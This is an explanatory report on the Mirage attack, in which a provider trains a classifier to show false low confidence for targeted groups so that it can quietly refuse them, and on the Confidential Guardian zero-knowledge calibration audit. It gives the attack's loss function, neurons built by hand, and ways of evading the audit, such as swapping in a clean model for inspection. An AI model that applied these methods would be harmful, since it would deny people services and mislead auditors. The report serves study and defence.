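# The Mirage attack and Confidential Guardian: faked uncertainty in AI models and how to audit for it

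## How can "the model is not sure" be used to refuse people?

Many machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, can decline to make a prediction. When the model gives even its most likely category a low probability, the system hands the case to a person or a slower procedure. The Mirage attack abuses this option. An institution trains its model to report low confidence for people the institution has picked, even though the model still classifies them correctly, and then turns them away, citing caution. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi et al., 2025) presented both the attack and an audit, also called Confidential Guardian, that aims to detect it.

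Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the attack with a lender that wants to keep certain applicants out but could attract a regulator's attention by openly rejecting many of them. The lender instead marks these applicants "uncertain", supposedly because the model has low confidence. They then face a convoluted review or demanding extra requirements, and eventually give up. Because the lender never issues a denial, a regulator who counts rejections sees fewer of them. Rabanser and colleagues think healthcare providers and government agencies could do the same with the services they provide.

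The lender is hypothetical. Rabanser and colleagues report no case of a real institution doing this, and they ran their experiments on synthetic data and public research datasets. Those experiments test whether the trick is feasible and whether an outsider could detect it, but how often anyone tries it is unknown.

### Abstention

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible category, or class, and these probabilities add up to 1. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the most likely class. The system outputs that class if the confidence is at or above a set number, the confidence cutoff, and abstains otherwise. With a cutoff of 0.8, a model for chest X-rays would report "no fluid around the lung" at a confidence of 0.95 but leave the X-ray to a radiologist at 0.6.

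The idea of letting a model abstain when it is unsure goes back to the 1950s. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a natural approach where mistakes have serious consequences and a human expert can take over, as in medicine or criminal justice. In many applications, more confident predictions are more often right, so raising the confidence cutoff usually improves accuracy on the cases the model still answers, but leaves more cases unanswered.

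A model can also have low confidence for legitimate reasons. The input may be unlike anything in the training data, or belong to a rare type with few examples. The available facts may also not determine the outcome. If two loan applicants have identical files but one repays and the other defaults, no model could have told them apart. Low confidence looks the same to an applicant whatever caused it, so someone who is told that the model was unsure cannot find out whether their case was actually hard.

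The original paper defines its abstention threshold τ in two conflicting ways. In the equation, the model answers when its uncertainty, which is one minus its confidence, is below τ. In the sentence next to the equation, the model abstains when its confidence is below τ. With τ = 0.3, the model would abstain at any confidence of 0.7 or less under the equation, but only below 0.3 under the sentence. The two rules match only at τ = 0.5, apart from exact ties. This slip in notation doesn't affect the paper's argument. In this report, "confidence cutoff" always means the confidence below which the model abstains.

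### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. For example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right nine times in ten is calibrated if it always gives a confidence of 0.9. If it always gives 0.45 instead, it is just as accurate but badly calibrated.

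Nobody can check calibration on a single prediction, since it is either right or wrong. The usual method is to run the model on many examples with known answers and sort its predictions into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins of equal width. A reliability diagram then plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every bin falls on the diagonal. The model is underconfident in bins above the diagonal, where predictions are right more often than their confidence implies, and overconfident in bins below it.

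The vertical distance from the diagonal is the bin error. For bin $B_m$ it is $|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)|$, the gap between the bin's accuracy and its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps and gives each bin a weight equal to its share of all predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

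Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ the total number of predictions.

Because the ECE weights each bin by its share of the predictions, a large error in a small group can add little to it. Suppose a model makes 2,000 predictions. In 100 of them its confidence lies between 0.4 and 0.5, with an average of 0.45, and 90 of these 100 are right. The other 1,900 fall into other bins and are perfectly calibrated. (The model must have at least three classes, because with two the more likely one always gets 0.5 or more.) The bin error for the 100 is |0.90 − 0.45| = 0.45, but the ECE is only 100/2,000 × 0.45 = 0.0225.

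On the reliability diagram, one point is far above the diagonal, but the average error hardly changes. An ECE of 0.0225 would not alarm anyone who looked only at that number. Three of the five models that Rabanser and colleagues trained without any attack had a higher ECE. Yet with a cutoff of 0.5, the system would abstain on all 100 of these people, even though the model classified 90 of them correctly. If the uncertainty had been genuine, we would expect about 45 correct answers.

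### The attacker and the auditor

The attacker here is the provider, the institution that trains and runs the model. In most work on attacks against machine learning, it is an outsider who breaks into or tampers with the system. The provider has full control over training and picks a target region, the set of inputs on which it wants the model to appear uncertain. It can define this region by features, such as a combination of age and loan purpose, or by collecting examples of the people it wants to target.

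The provider wants the model's confidence in the target region to fall below the cutoff. It also wants the correct class to remain the top prediction there, which Mirage achieves with a special training objective for those inputs. Even though the provider intends to refuse these people, it wants correct predictions because it still has a use for them, and because a model with many wrong answers in one region would fail an accuracy audit.

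An accuracy audit counts how often the model's top class matches the true answer, ignoring the probability the model gave that class. A borrower who will repay, and whom the model classes as a repayer, counts as one correct answer whether the confidence was 0.99 or 0.51. Breaking the count down by group does not expose the problem either, since accuracy in the target region is as good as it was before the attack. If the auditor scores only the cases the system answered, the abstentions are not counted.

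An auditor could instead count abstentions. Many abstentions in one group would look suspicious, but the provider can reply that those cases are harder, which is sometimes true. To test that claim, the auditor needs to compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on those same people, which is why the audit checks calibration.

The auditor can have a reference set, a collection of labelled examples on which to run the audit, but it does not see the model's parameters or training data, which the provider regards as its intellectual property. If the provider only sent back a list of confidence values, it could make them up or compute them with a clean model that it keeps for inspections.

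Cryptography offers two tools against this. A commitment works roughly like a sealed envelope. The provider seals its model and hands over the seal; the auditor cannot read the contents, and the provider cannot swap them later without the auditor noticing. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the provider convince the auditor that the hidden contents satisfy some condition which both have agreed on in public. Such proofs have three properties:

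- Completeness: if the hidden data do satisfy the condition, an honest provider can always convince the auditor.
- Soundness: if they do not, the provider cannot convince the auditor, however it departs from the rules (strictly, its chance of success is negligibly small).
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns that the condition holds and nothing else about the data, even if the auditor is the one who cheats.

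One condition of this kind is "the committed model, run on this input, produces this output". A proof of it is called a proof of inference. It rules out invented confidence values, but by itself it does not protect against Mirage. A Mirage model does compute the low confidence that the provider reports, because the false uncertainty is built into its parameters, so the proof succeeds. Confidential Guardian therefore also has the provider prove a condition on the committed model's calibration over the reference set.

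### Outsiders, accidents and the law

Abstention can also be exploited when the provider is honest. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes an attack on systems with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input could have changed the model's answer. When the proof fails, the system abstains and passes the input to a fallback, which is often slower or more expensive. The attacker either supplies the institution with a doctored model or slips examples into its training data, then causes abstentions by adding a hidden trigger to inputs. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to cut the share of predictions the certifier could verify by up to 95 percentage points. This attack harms the institution by sending its fallback more cases than planned, whereas in Mirage the institution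 is the attacker and needs no trigger, because it targets ordinary applications from people in the target region.

Jones and colleagues found that letting a model abstain can harm some groups even without an attacker. They let models abstain on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, and measured how accurate the remaining answers were for different groups. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases, but the gains went mostly to groups whose accuracy was already high. On one text dataset, when the model answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to predict hair colour, the worst-off group's accuracy fell.

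The cause was shortcuts in the training data. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on untreated patients, who have the fluid but no tube and for whom the answer matters most. A disparity under abstention is therefore poor evidence of intent. The worst-off groups in these experiments had an unusual number of confident wrong answers, while Mirage lowers the model's confidence in correct answers. A reliability diagram can help tell the two apart, because overconfidence and underconfidence appear on opposite sides of the diagonal.

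Intent has also come to matter more in American credit law, but the hypothetical lender would still owe its applicants an answer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to contain an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking lending policy could be unlawful because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in a rule of April 2026, which took effect on July 21 according to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two groups sued over the rule in October. The summary of the amendments in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to the duty to notify applicants, and sending someone to review does not suspend that duty. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to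 tell the applicant of an approval, a counteroffer or a refusal. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or notice of the right to ask for them, and it cannot simply cite internal standards or a failed score as the reason. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, covers a case very close to the hypothetical one. If a score falls into a "gray band" and the lender denies the loan after a human assessment, the reasons it discloses must come from both stages. A lender could still avoid issuing a denial or giving reasons if its review were tiresome enough that applicants gave up. It may decide what information it requires, although the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* obliges it to gather missing items with reasonable diligence. If it asks in writing for more documents, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that it will otherwise drop the application, it owes nothing further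 to an applicant who fails to reply.

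## How does Mirage lower confidence and keep the right answer?

A provider that wants to refuse people while appearing cautious needs a model that ranks the correct class first but gives it a low probability. Rabanser and colleagues prove that a provider can turn an ordinary network into such a model by manually adding neurons. They then get a similar effect with much less work by changing the training objective.

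Both methods depend on how a neural network computes its probabilities. The network first gives each class a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the scores. If the other classes' scores rise almost to the level of the top one, the confidence drops but the answer stays the same.

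### Adding neurons by hand

The proof is about feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction only. The provider picks some of the input features and sets a lower and an upper limit for each. All inputs within these limits form a box $S$. The provider also picks a vector $c$ with one number for each class, none of them negative. By Lemma 4.1 of the paper, it can then add neurons that change the original scores $f(x)$ to

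$$f'(x)=\begin{cases} f(x)+c & \text{if } x\in S,\\ f(x) & \text{if } x\notin S.\end{cases}$$

The ban on negative numbers stops the provider from lowering the top score directly, but raising all the other scores by the same amount has the same effect on the probabilities. The ban therefore doesn't limit which probabilities the provider can produce. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, credits the exact statement of this result and its proof to Olive Franzese, a co-author.

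The added neurons are ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the box covers applicants aged 25 to 35. Three small assemblies of neurons detect them:

- The lower-bound unit outputs 0 up to age 25, rises to 1 at age 26 and stays there. It computes ReLU(age − 25) − ReLU(age − 26), which at age 30 is 5 − 4 = 1.
- The upper-bound unit outputs 1 up to age 34, falls to 0 at age 35 and stays there.
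- The AND unit adds the two outputs, subtracts 1 and passes on the result if it is positive. It outputs 1 at age 30, but 0 at ages 20 and 40, where only one of the other two units is on.

More neurons carry this signal unchanged to the last hidden layer, where the network multiplies it by each number in $c$ and adds the results to the class scores. The detector for one feature uses eleven neurons in four layers. A box that limits several features needs a detector for each, plus another AND step to join them, which the proof does not describe in detail.

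At age 25.5 the AND unit outputs 0.5, so this applicant gets only half of $c$. Some ramp is unavoidable because a ReLU network's output is continuous, so the lemma does not strictly hold in a thin strip just inside the edge of the box. This exception hardly helps the people in the box, since the provider can make the strip so thin that nobody in a given dataset falls into it.

Suppose a model with three classes gives an input the scores (4, 1, 0), so its confidence in class 1 is 0.94. If the provider adds the shift $c$ = (0, 2.5, 3.5), the scores become (4, 3.5, 3.5) and the confidence falls to about 0.45. Class 1 is still the most likely, since the other two classes have probabilities of about 0.27 each. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system would now abstain.

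The lemma does not guarantee that every input in the box keeps its label. Another input might start with the scores (3, 1.5, 0), which put class 1 on top with a confidence of 0.79. The same shift changes these scores to (3, 4, 3.5), so the answer becomes class 2. For an input with the scores (0, 1, 4), the shift raises the confidence in class 3 from 0.94 to 0.98. A fixed vector therefore works as intended only if the inputs in the box mostly share a top class and that class has a clear lead. The provider could cut the region into smaller boxes and give each its own vector, but this takes more neurons. Rabanser and colleagues call the method cumbersome for this reason.

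### Proofs of training

Since a provider can always build such a network, Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an audit needs more than a proof of inference. A zero-knowledge proof of training would show that the parameters came from an agreed training procedure, which would rule out neurons added by hand. In his thesis, Rabanser names such proofs as a future step because they could certify the exact loss (the quantity that training minimises) and so prevent a hidden change to it. The 2025 paper calls the existing methods infeasible except for simple models. They have improved but are still slow. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that one such system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step on VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove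 every step for a large language model, and their own system leaves the training process out of the proof.

Even an efficient proof of training would have to cover the data as well as the loss. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a provider could also lower confidence by flipping labels or adding noise to the training examples. They expect this to be harder to tune than Mirage and to risk more accuracy, but it would let a provider fake uncertainty without changing the loss.

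### The Mirage training objective

Mirage needs no hand-built neurons and no box. This matters for images in particular, since no simple set of limits on pixel values picks out the photos of willow trees. The provider only has to mark which training examples belong to the target region, written $R$ here. The model then trains on two different losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\mathbb{1}[x\notin R]\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y)+\mathbb{1}[x\in R]\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,t_{\varepsilon}(\cdot\mid x,y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

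The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each example counts towards only one of the losses. From here on, $f(\ell\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $\ell$. Outside the target region the loss is the usual cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log f(y\mid x)$, which is smallest when the true class $y$ gets a probability of 1. Inside the region it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from a target distribution $t_\varepsilon$:

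$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,t_\varepsilon)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{C} f(\ell\mid x)\,\log\frac{f(\ell\mid x)}{t_{\varepsilon}(\ell\mid x,y)}$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With $C$ classes, the target is

$$t_{\varepsilon}(\ell\mid x,y)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon+\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } \ell=y,\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } \ell\neq y.\end{cases}$$

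This distribution spreads a share of 1 − ε evenly over all the classes and gives the remaining ε to the true class, so the true class leads every other class by exactly ε. With three classes and ε = 0.15, the target confidence is 0.15 + 0.85/3 = 0.433, and the other two classes get 0.283 each. The target confidence falls to 0.193 with 20 classes and the same ε, and is 0.60 with two classes and ε = 0.20. A lender with a repay-or-default model would need a cutoff somewhat above 0.60 to refuse the applicants it targets.

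In the three-class example, the KL term is 0.59 (using natural logarithms) at the original probabilities, with 0.94 on the true class. At the shifted probabilities, with about 0.45 on the true class, it is less than 0.001. If the model put the 0.45 on a wrong class instead, the term would be about 0.08. So the loss favours the right answer, but it penalises high confidence far more than it penalises ranking a wrong class first.

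The target region may also contain people whose outcome nobody could predict. Suppose that 70% of applicants with a certain file repay. The training data then pairs the same input with two different labels, and with ε = 0.20 the average loss is smallest when the model gives "repays" a probability of about 0.54. That is closer to 0.5 than the 0.60 target, but the more common outcome still gets the higher probability. For any number of classes and any ε above 0, the most probable class ranks first when the loss is at its minimum, so in principle the attack need not reduce accuracy. In practice the lead can be very small, and imperfect training can reverse it.

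Rabanser and colleagues also describe some variations. A weight λ between 0 and 1 can set the importance of the loss inside the region relative to the loss outside it. They expect a higher λ to lower confidence more reliably but possibly reduce accuracy there. The provider can also restrict the doubt to plausible classes, so that an image of a willow looks uncertain only between similar categories. With two plausible classes out of three and ε = 0.15, the target confidence rises from 0.433 to 0.575. In another variant, the provider chooses how to divide the doubt among the wrong classes, and ε becomes the true class's entire probability. With three classes, ε = 0.15 and an even split, each wrong class gets 0.425 and the correct one ranks last. For the correct class to rank first under this even split, ε must be above one third.

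### Label smoothing and regression

The Mirage target looks much like the one used in label smoothing, a common and harmless training technique. Label smoothing mixes the usual training target, which puts all the probability on the true class, with a uniform distribution. If the uniform part has weight $s$, the true class gets probability $1-s+s/C$, which is the Mirage target with ε = 1 − $s$. Label smoothing applies to every training example and is meant to improve accuracy on new data, whereas Mirage uses the smoothed target only in the target region, to lower confidence there. The two losses also put the model's probabilities and the target in opposite positions in the KL formula, although both are smallest when the probabilities match the target.

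Label smoothing can still unintentionally make abstention worse. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that differed only in the amount of smoothing. When they allowed an error rate of 1% on the ImageNet photo collection, the smoothed models could answer almost none of the cases. They argue that smoothing lowers the top score more when the model is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which makes correct and incorrect answers harder to tell apart by confidence.

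Mirage also has a version for regression, where the model predicts a number and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. Inside the target region, a penalty pulls the logarithm of the variance towards a higher value that the provider chooses. Rabanser and colleagues tried this on a synthetic curve. In the target region the real noise had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and they set the target to 2. The attacked model's uncertainty band clearly widened there. Their paper is ambiguous about what keeps the predicted number correct. Its formula has only the variance penalty inside the region, but the text describes that penalty as an addition to the normal loss.

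### The experiments

Rabanser and colleagues began each classification experiment with an honest model, which they trained with cross-entropy on the whole dataset. They then calibrated it by temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a single number so that confidence fits accuracy better. This does not change which class comes first. Finally they fine-tuned the model with the Mirage loss, that is, they trained it further from where it stood. They used five datasets:

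- Gaussian mixture: synthetic points in a plane, drawn from three clouds that serve as the classes. The model has one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and the target region is a rectangle within one cloud.
- CIFAR-100: small photos of 100 kinds of things in 20 broader classes. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, predicts the broader class. The target region is the willows, which belong to the class of trees.
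- UTKFace: photos of faces. A larger ResNet-50 sorts them into 12 age groups of ten years each, and the target region is white men.
- Credit: loan records, from which a small network predicts whether the borrower will repay. The target region is applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want a home-improvement loan.
- Adult: records of individuals, from which a small network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The target region is married people in professional specialty jobs.

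The origin of the Credit data is unclear. The paper cites the German Credit dataset of 1994, which has only 1,000 records and no credit scores, but this experiment's reference set alone has 9,000 records.

The table gives the accuracy before and after the attack at the main setting of ε. The target confidences follow from the formula above.

| Dataset | ε | Target confidence | Share of data in target region | Overall accuracy, before → after | Accuracy in target region, before → after |
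|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.15 | 0.433 | 5.31% | 97.62% → 97.58% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 0.193 | 1.00% | 83.98% → 83.92% | 91.98% → 92.15% |
| UTKFace | 0.15 | 0.221 | 22.92% | 56.91% → 56.98% | 61.68% → 61.75% |
| Credit | 0.20 | 0.600 | 2.16% | 91.71% → 91.78% | 93.61% → 93.73% |
| Adult | 0.10 | 0.550 | 8.39% | 85.02% → 84.93% | 76.32% → 76.25% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset. The largest change inside a target region was a rise of 0.17 points for the willows. That is too small to mean anything, since the region has only 100 pictures (1% of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images) and a single picture changes its accuracy by a whole point. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would find nothing wrong with any of the five models.

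On four of the five datasets, the honest model was more accurate inside the target region than overall. The willows, for example, were easier to classify than the average image. If a provider claimed that these cases were unusually hard, its own accuracy figures would show otherwise. The claim would have some basis only on Adult, where the honest model's accuracy was 76% in the target region and 85% overall.

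Rabanser and colleagues repeated the attack with other target regions, including orchids, women's faces, husbands with more than 13 years of education and loans above $20,000. For these, they show plots of the confidence values and reliability diagrams but no accuracy figures. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack that needs no retraining. It changes the confidence of models that process both images and text, but not their answers. This attack requires access to the model's internals and must be repeated for each input, whereas Mirage affects every input in the target region once training is done.

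The stated aim of Mirage is a system that "overwhelmingly rejects" people in the target region, but the paper has no table of abstention rates and does not report which cutoff a provider would use. Its evidence is the plots, where confidence values in the target region form a separate hump at the low end. The plots mark the hump's expected position at 1/C + ε, slightly above the target in the formula. For Credit, the mark would be at 0.70 instead of 0.60.

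The closest substitute for an abstention rate is the overlap between the confidence values inside and outside the target region. At the main settings, it ranges from 0.02 on the Gaussian data to 0.19 on Adult. If this number is the area shared by the two confidence distributions, then on Adult the share of people inside the region who pass the cutoff and the share of people outside it who are refused must add up to at least 19%, whatever the cutoff. Adult has about eleven times as many people outside the region as inside it, so a cutoff that refused a tenth of those outside would refuse more of them than there are people inside.

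## What does Confidential Guardian prove, and at what cost?

In Confidential Guardian, the provider must prove that none of the model's bin errors on the reference set exceeds α, a limit both sides know in advance.

### The audit step by step

Rabanser and colleagues set out the protocol in their Algorithm 1. The reference set, the number of bins $B$ and α are public. The audit then runs as follows:

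1. The provider commits to its model and to every reference example with its true label.
2. The provider runs the model on each example and gives a proof of inference. This produces class probabilities in committed form, so the auditor cannot read them. The top class and the confidence follow from these probabilities, also in committed form.
3. The provider sorts the predictions into $B$ bins of equal width. For each bin, the protocol keeps three hidden totals: the number of predictions (Bin), the sum of their confidences (Conf) and the number of correct ones (Acc).
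4. The provider proves for each bin whether the bin error is within α.
5. The provider reveals a single bit, which is 1 if every bin passed and 0 otherwise.

In step 3, the bin number is the confidence times $B$, rounded down. With ten bins, a confidence of 0.45 belongs in bin 4, which covers 0.4 to 0.5. The bin number has to stay secret, because the auditor knows the example and would otherwise learn roughly how confident the model was about it. With an ordinary array, the auditor could see which entry changed, so the protocol uses zero-knowledge arrays, a tool from earlier work by Franzese and others. These arrays let the provider update an entry and prove that it was the correct entry without revealing which entry it was.

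The condition in step 4 does not need a division. Bin $b$ passes if

$$\bigl|\mathrm{Acc}[b]-\mathrm{Conf}[b]\bigr|\le\alpha\cdot\mathrm{Bin}[b].$$

Dividing both sides by the number of predictions gives the bin error on the left and α on the right. An empty bin passes because both sides are 0.

The stated guarantee of Algorithm 1 is an expected calibration error (ECE) below α, but the algorithm applies a stricter check, which requires the error in every bin to be within α. A model that passes must also have an ECE within α, since the ECE is a weighted average of the bin errors, but a model with a low ECE can still fail. Take the earlier example of 2,000 predictions, where 90 of the 100 people in one bin were classified correctly at an average confidence of 0.45. For this bin, Acc is 90 and Conf is 45, a difference of 45. With α = 0.05, the largest difference allowed is 5, so the model fails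 even though its ECE is only 0.0225. The stricter check is well suited to detecting Mirage, because the attack concentrates its miscalibration in one bin and perhaps its neighbours.

The strict check can also fail an honest model when a bin is nearly empty. If a bin contains a single prediction with a confidence of 0.6, its error is 0.4 if the prediction is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. The auditor therefore needs either wide bins or enough examples in each non-empty bin.

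The pseudocode also has a small indexing error. It numbers the bins from 0 when it sorts the predictions but from 1 when it checks them, so a literal implementation would skip the lowest bin. With 20 classes and a small enough ε, a Mirage model could put its targets in that bin.

When a model fails the audit, the auditor does not learn which bin caused the failure or how large the error was. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further, since a model can also be miscalibrated by accident.

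### Why the provider cannot change a number

A provider with a Mirage model would like to change some numbers after committing to them, for instance by raising a confidence of 0.45 to 0.85. Authentication codes prevent this. For each hidden value $x$, the provider holds $x$ and a number $M$ called the tag. The auditor holds a random key $K$ for that value and a second key Δ, which is the same for all values. The numbers satisfy

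$$M=K+\Delta x.$$

To reveal a value, the provider sends $x$ and $M$, and the auditor checks the equation. Suppose $K$ = 20, Δ = 7 and $x$ = 3, so $M$ = 41. To pass off the value as 5, the provider would need the tag 20 + 7 × 5 = 55. In general, it would have to add Δ times the change in $x$ to the old tag, which it cannot do without knowing Δ. It can only guess Δ, because for every possible Δ there is a $K$ that gives the same tag for $x$.

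The real protocol does its arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements. A guess succeeds with a probability of one divided by that number. In a field with 2<sup>61</sup> elements, for example, the chance is below one in a billion billion. The auditor's keys contain no information about $x$, because $K$ is random and independent of it.

The equation also holds for sums: if the provider adds two values and their tags, the auditor only has to add the two keys $K$, and they don't need to exchange messages. The bin totals are sums, and Rabanser and colleagues chose the ECE partly because their cryptographic tools handle such linear calculations very efficiently. Multiplying two hidden values requires the parties to communicate, and a neural network needs a great many multiplications.

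Only the auditor can check these tags, and the auditor could also forge them, since anyone who knows $K$ and Δ can compute a valid tag for any value. A record of the audit therefore proves nothing to a third party, and an applicant who hears that the model passed has to trust the auditor.

### What an audit costs

Rabanser and colleagues measured the resources the protocol needs by simulating both parties on one laptop, a MacBook Pro with an M1 chip. They ran the protocol for the Gaussian, Credit and Adult models, and made estimates for the two image models using Mystique, an existing system for proofs of inference. The last column of the table multiplies the time they report per example by 1,000.

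| Dataset | Time per example | Data exchanged per example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.033 s | 440.8 KB | 33 s |
| Credit | 0.42 s | 2.79 MB | 7 minutes |
| Adult | 0.73 s | 4.84 MB | 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | under 333 s | under 1.27 GB | under 3.9 days |
| UTKFace | 333 s | 1.27 GB | 3.9 days |

At these rates, the 9,000 reference examples for Credit take about 63 minutes and 25 GB of communication, and the 4,741 reference faces for UTKFace take 18 days and 6 TB. The simulation sent nothing over a real network. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer alone would take over half an hour for Credit and five and a half days for UTKFace.

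A lender can easily spare an hour on a laptop, but eighteen days is a serious obstacle, although an institution would hardly use a laptop. Rabanser and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several machines or using a smaller reference set. Using several machines should work well because the model processes each example separately. A smaller set leaves fewer predictions in each bin, which makes the bin errors less reliable. The choice of α does not affect the running time.

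Proofs of inference have also become much faster since 2025. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a language model and prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that it proved about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second on a single H100, a data-centre chip. At full speed, FlashProve needs about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, while the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

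It reaches this speed only when it proves many requests together. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, a batch of 24 requests takes almost four minutes. It proves a single request at 17 tokens per second, so a request of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, takes about a minute. The proofs come after the model has replied.

Pogorelec (2026) gives the other resource requirements in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The commitment takes about 39 minutes per model and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving a response takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it. The security guarantee is also somewhat uncertain because Anthropic, which calls the work "intermediate progress", does not promise that its paper, its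 formally verified protocol and its running code all match.

FlashProve's speed suggests that current methods could audit a few thousand faces in far less than 18 days. The UTKFace network is hundreds of times smaller than the part of Maverick that is active for each token. The comparison is loose, though, because the hardware, network type and proof type all differ. FlashProve also proves which tokens a language model produced, whereas a calibration audit needs a classifier's probabilities. An audit would therefore need an adapted version of FlashProve, with added steps to sort predictions into bins and check the bins.

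### Proofs for live answers

The audit covers only the reference set. A provider could commit to an honest model, pass, and then use a Mirage model on real applicants. To rule this out, the provider has to prove each live answer against the commitment it used in the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. The provider publishes the commitment, which the auditor may sign. Each client then receives a proof that the answer came from running the committed model on the client's own input.

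When the system abstains, the proof would need to show that the model's confidence was below the cutoff, but it would not have to reveal the confidence itself. For a network like the one for Credit, this should take about 0.42 seconds and 2.79 MB, the same as one reference example. A lender with 1,000 applications a day would spend about seven minutes a day on proofs.

An applicant cannot use the authentication codes from the audit to check a proof, because they do not have the auditor's keys. The provider would need a public commitment that anyone can check a proof against, as in FlashProve. It would also have to show the auditor that this commitment contains the model that passed the audit.

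Another option is to keep auditing after deployment. Luck and colleagues review nine earlier auditing schemes, including one by Franzese and others from 2025 that certifies group fairness while the model is in use. Group fairness means that the model treats different groups alike by some agreed measure. The certificate covers the model's real decisions, but only for queries that clients have already submitted.

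Calibration would be harder to monitor in this way than fairness measures that need only the decisions themselves, such as the share of each group that gets a loan. A bin error also depends on the true outcomes, and the lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused, whose cases matter most here, would have repaid. The audit therefore still needs a reference set with known outcomes, drawn from somewhere other than the refused applications.

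### When the provider sees the reference set

Luck and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Confidential Guardian, found that an audit on data the provider already knows may not predict how the model behaves on fresh data. They reviewed nine schemes, which did not include Confidential Guardian, but the finding applies to it too. In Algorithm 1, the reference set is a public input and the provider commits to its model afterwards, so nothing in the algorithm prevents the provider from seeing the examples first.

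The auditor cannot solve this by keeping the reference set secret throughout, because the provider has to run its model on the examples. What the auditor can control is the order of events. Luck and colleagues propose the following one:

1. The provider commits to its finished model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample from the population that the audit is about and sends it to the provider.
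3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the agreed condition on this sample.

By the time the provider sees the sample, it can no longer change the model. The sample is therefore independent of both the model and its training data, and ordinary statistics can connect the result to the whole population. Luck and colleagues work this out for accuracy. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$ and passes any model whose error rate on $n$ examples is at most $t+\delta$. The probability of failing a model that meets the target is then at most

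$$2e^{-2n\delta^{2}}.$$

The same bound holds for the probability of passing a model whose true error rate is above $t+2\delta$. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, both probabilities are below 0.001. Keeping the same bound with δ = 0.01 requires four times as many examples. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 examples would take 70 minutes for Credit and 39 days for UTKFace.

Luck and colleagues also cover a fairness measure, but not calibration. Calibration needs more data because only the predictions in a given bin count towards that bin's error. Measuring one bin's error to within 0.05, using the same kind of bound and the same 0.001 limit, takes a little under 2,000 predictions in that bin. If the bin holds 2% of all cases, the auditor needs about 90,000 examples, and the proof for a Credit-sized model would take nearly 11 hours. This estimate is cautious, since such bounds usually require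 more data than necessary. For a small model, the main difficulty would probably be collecting 90,000 labelled cases that the provider has never seen.

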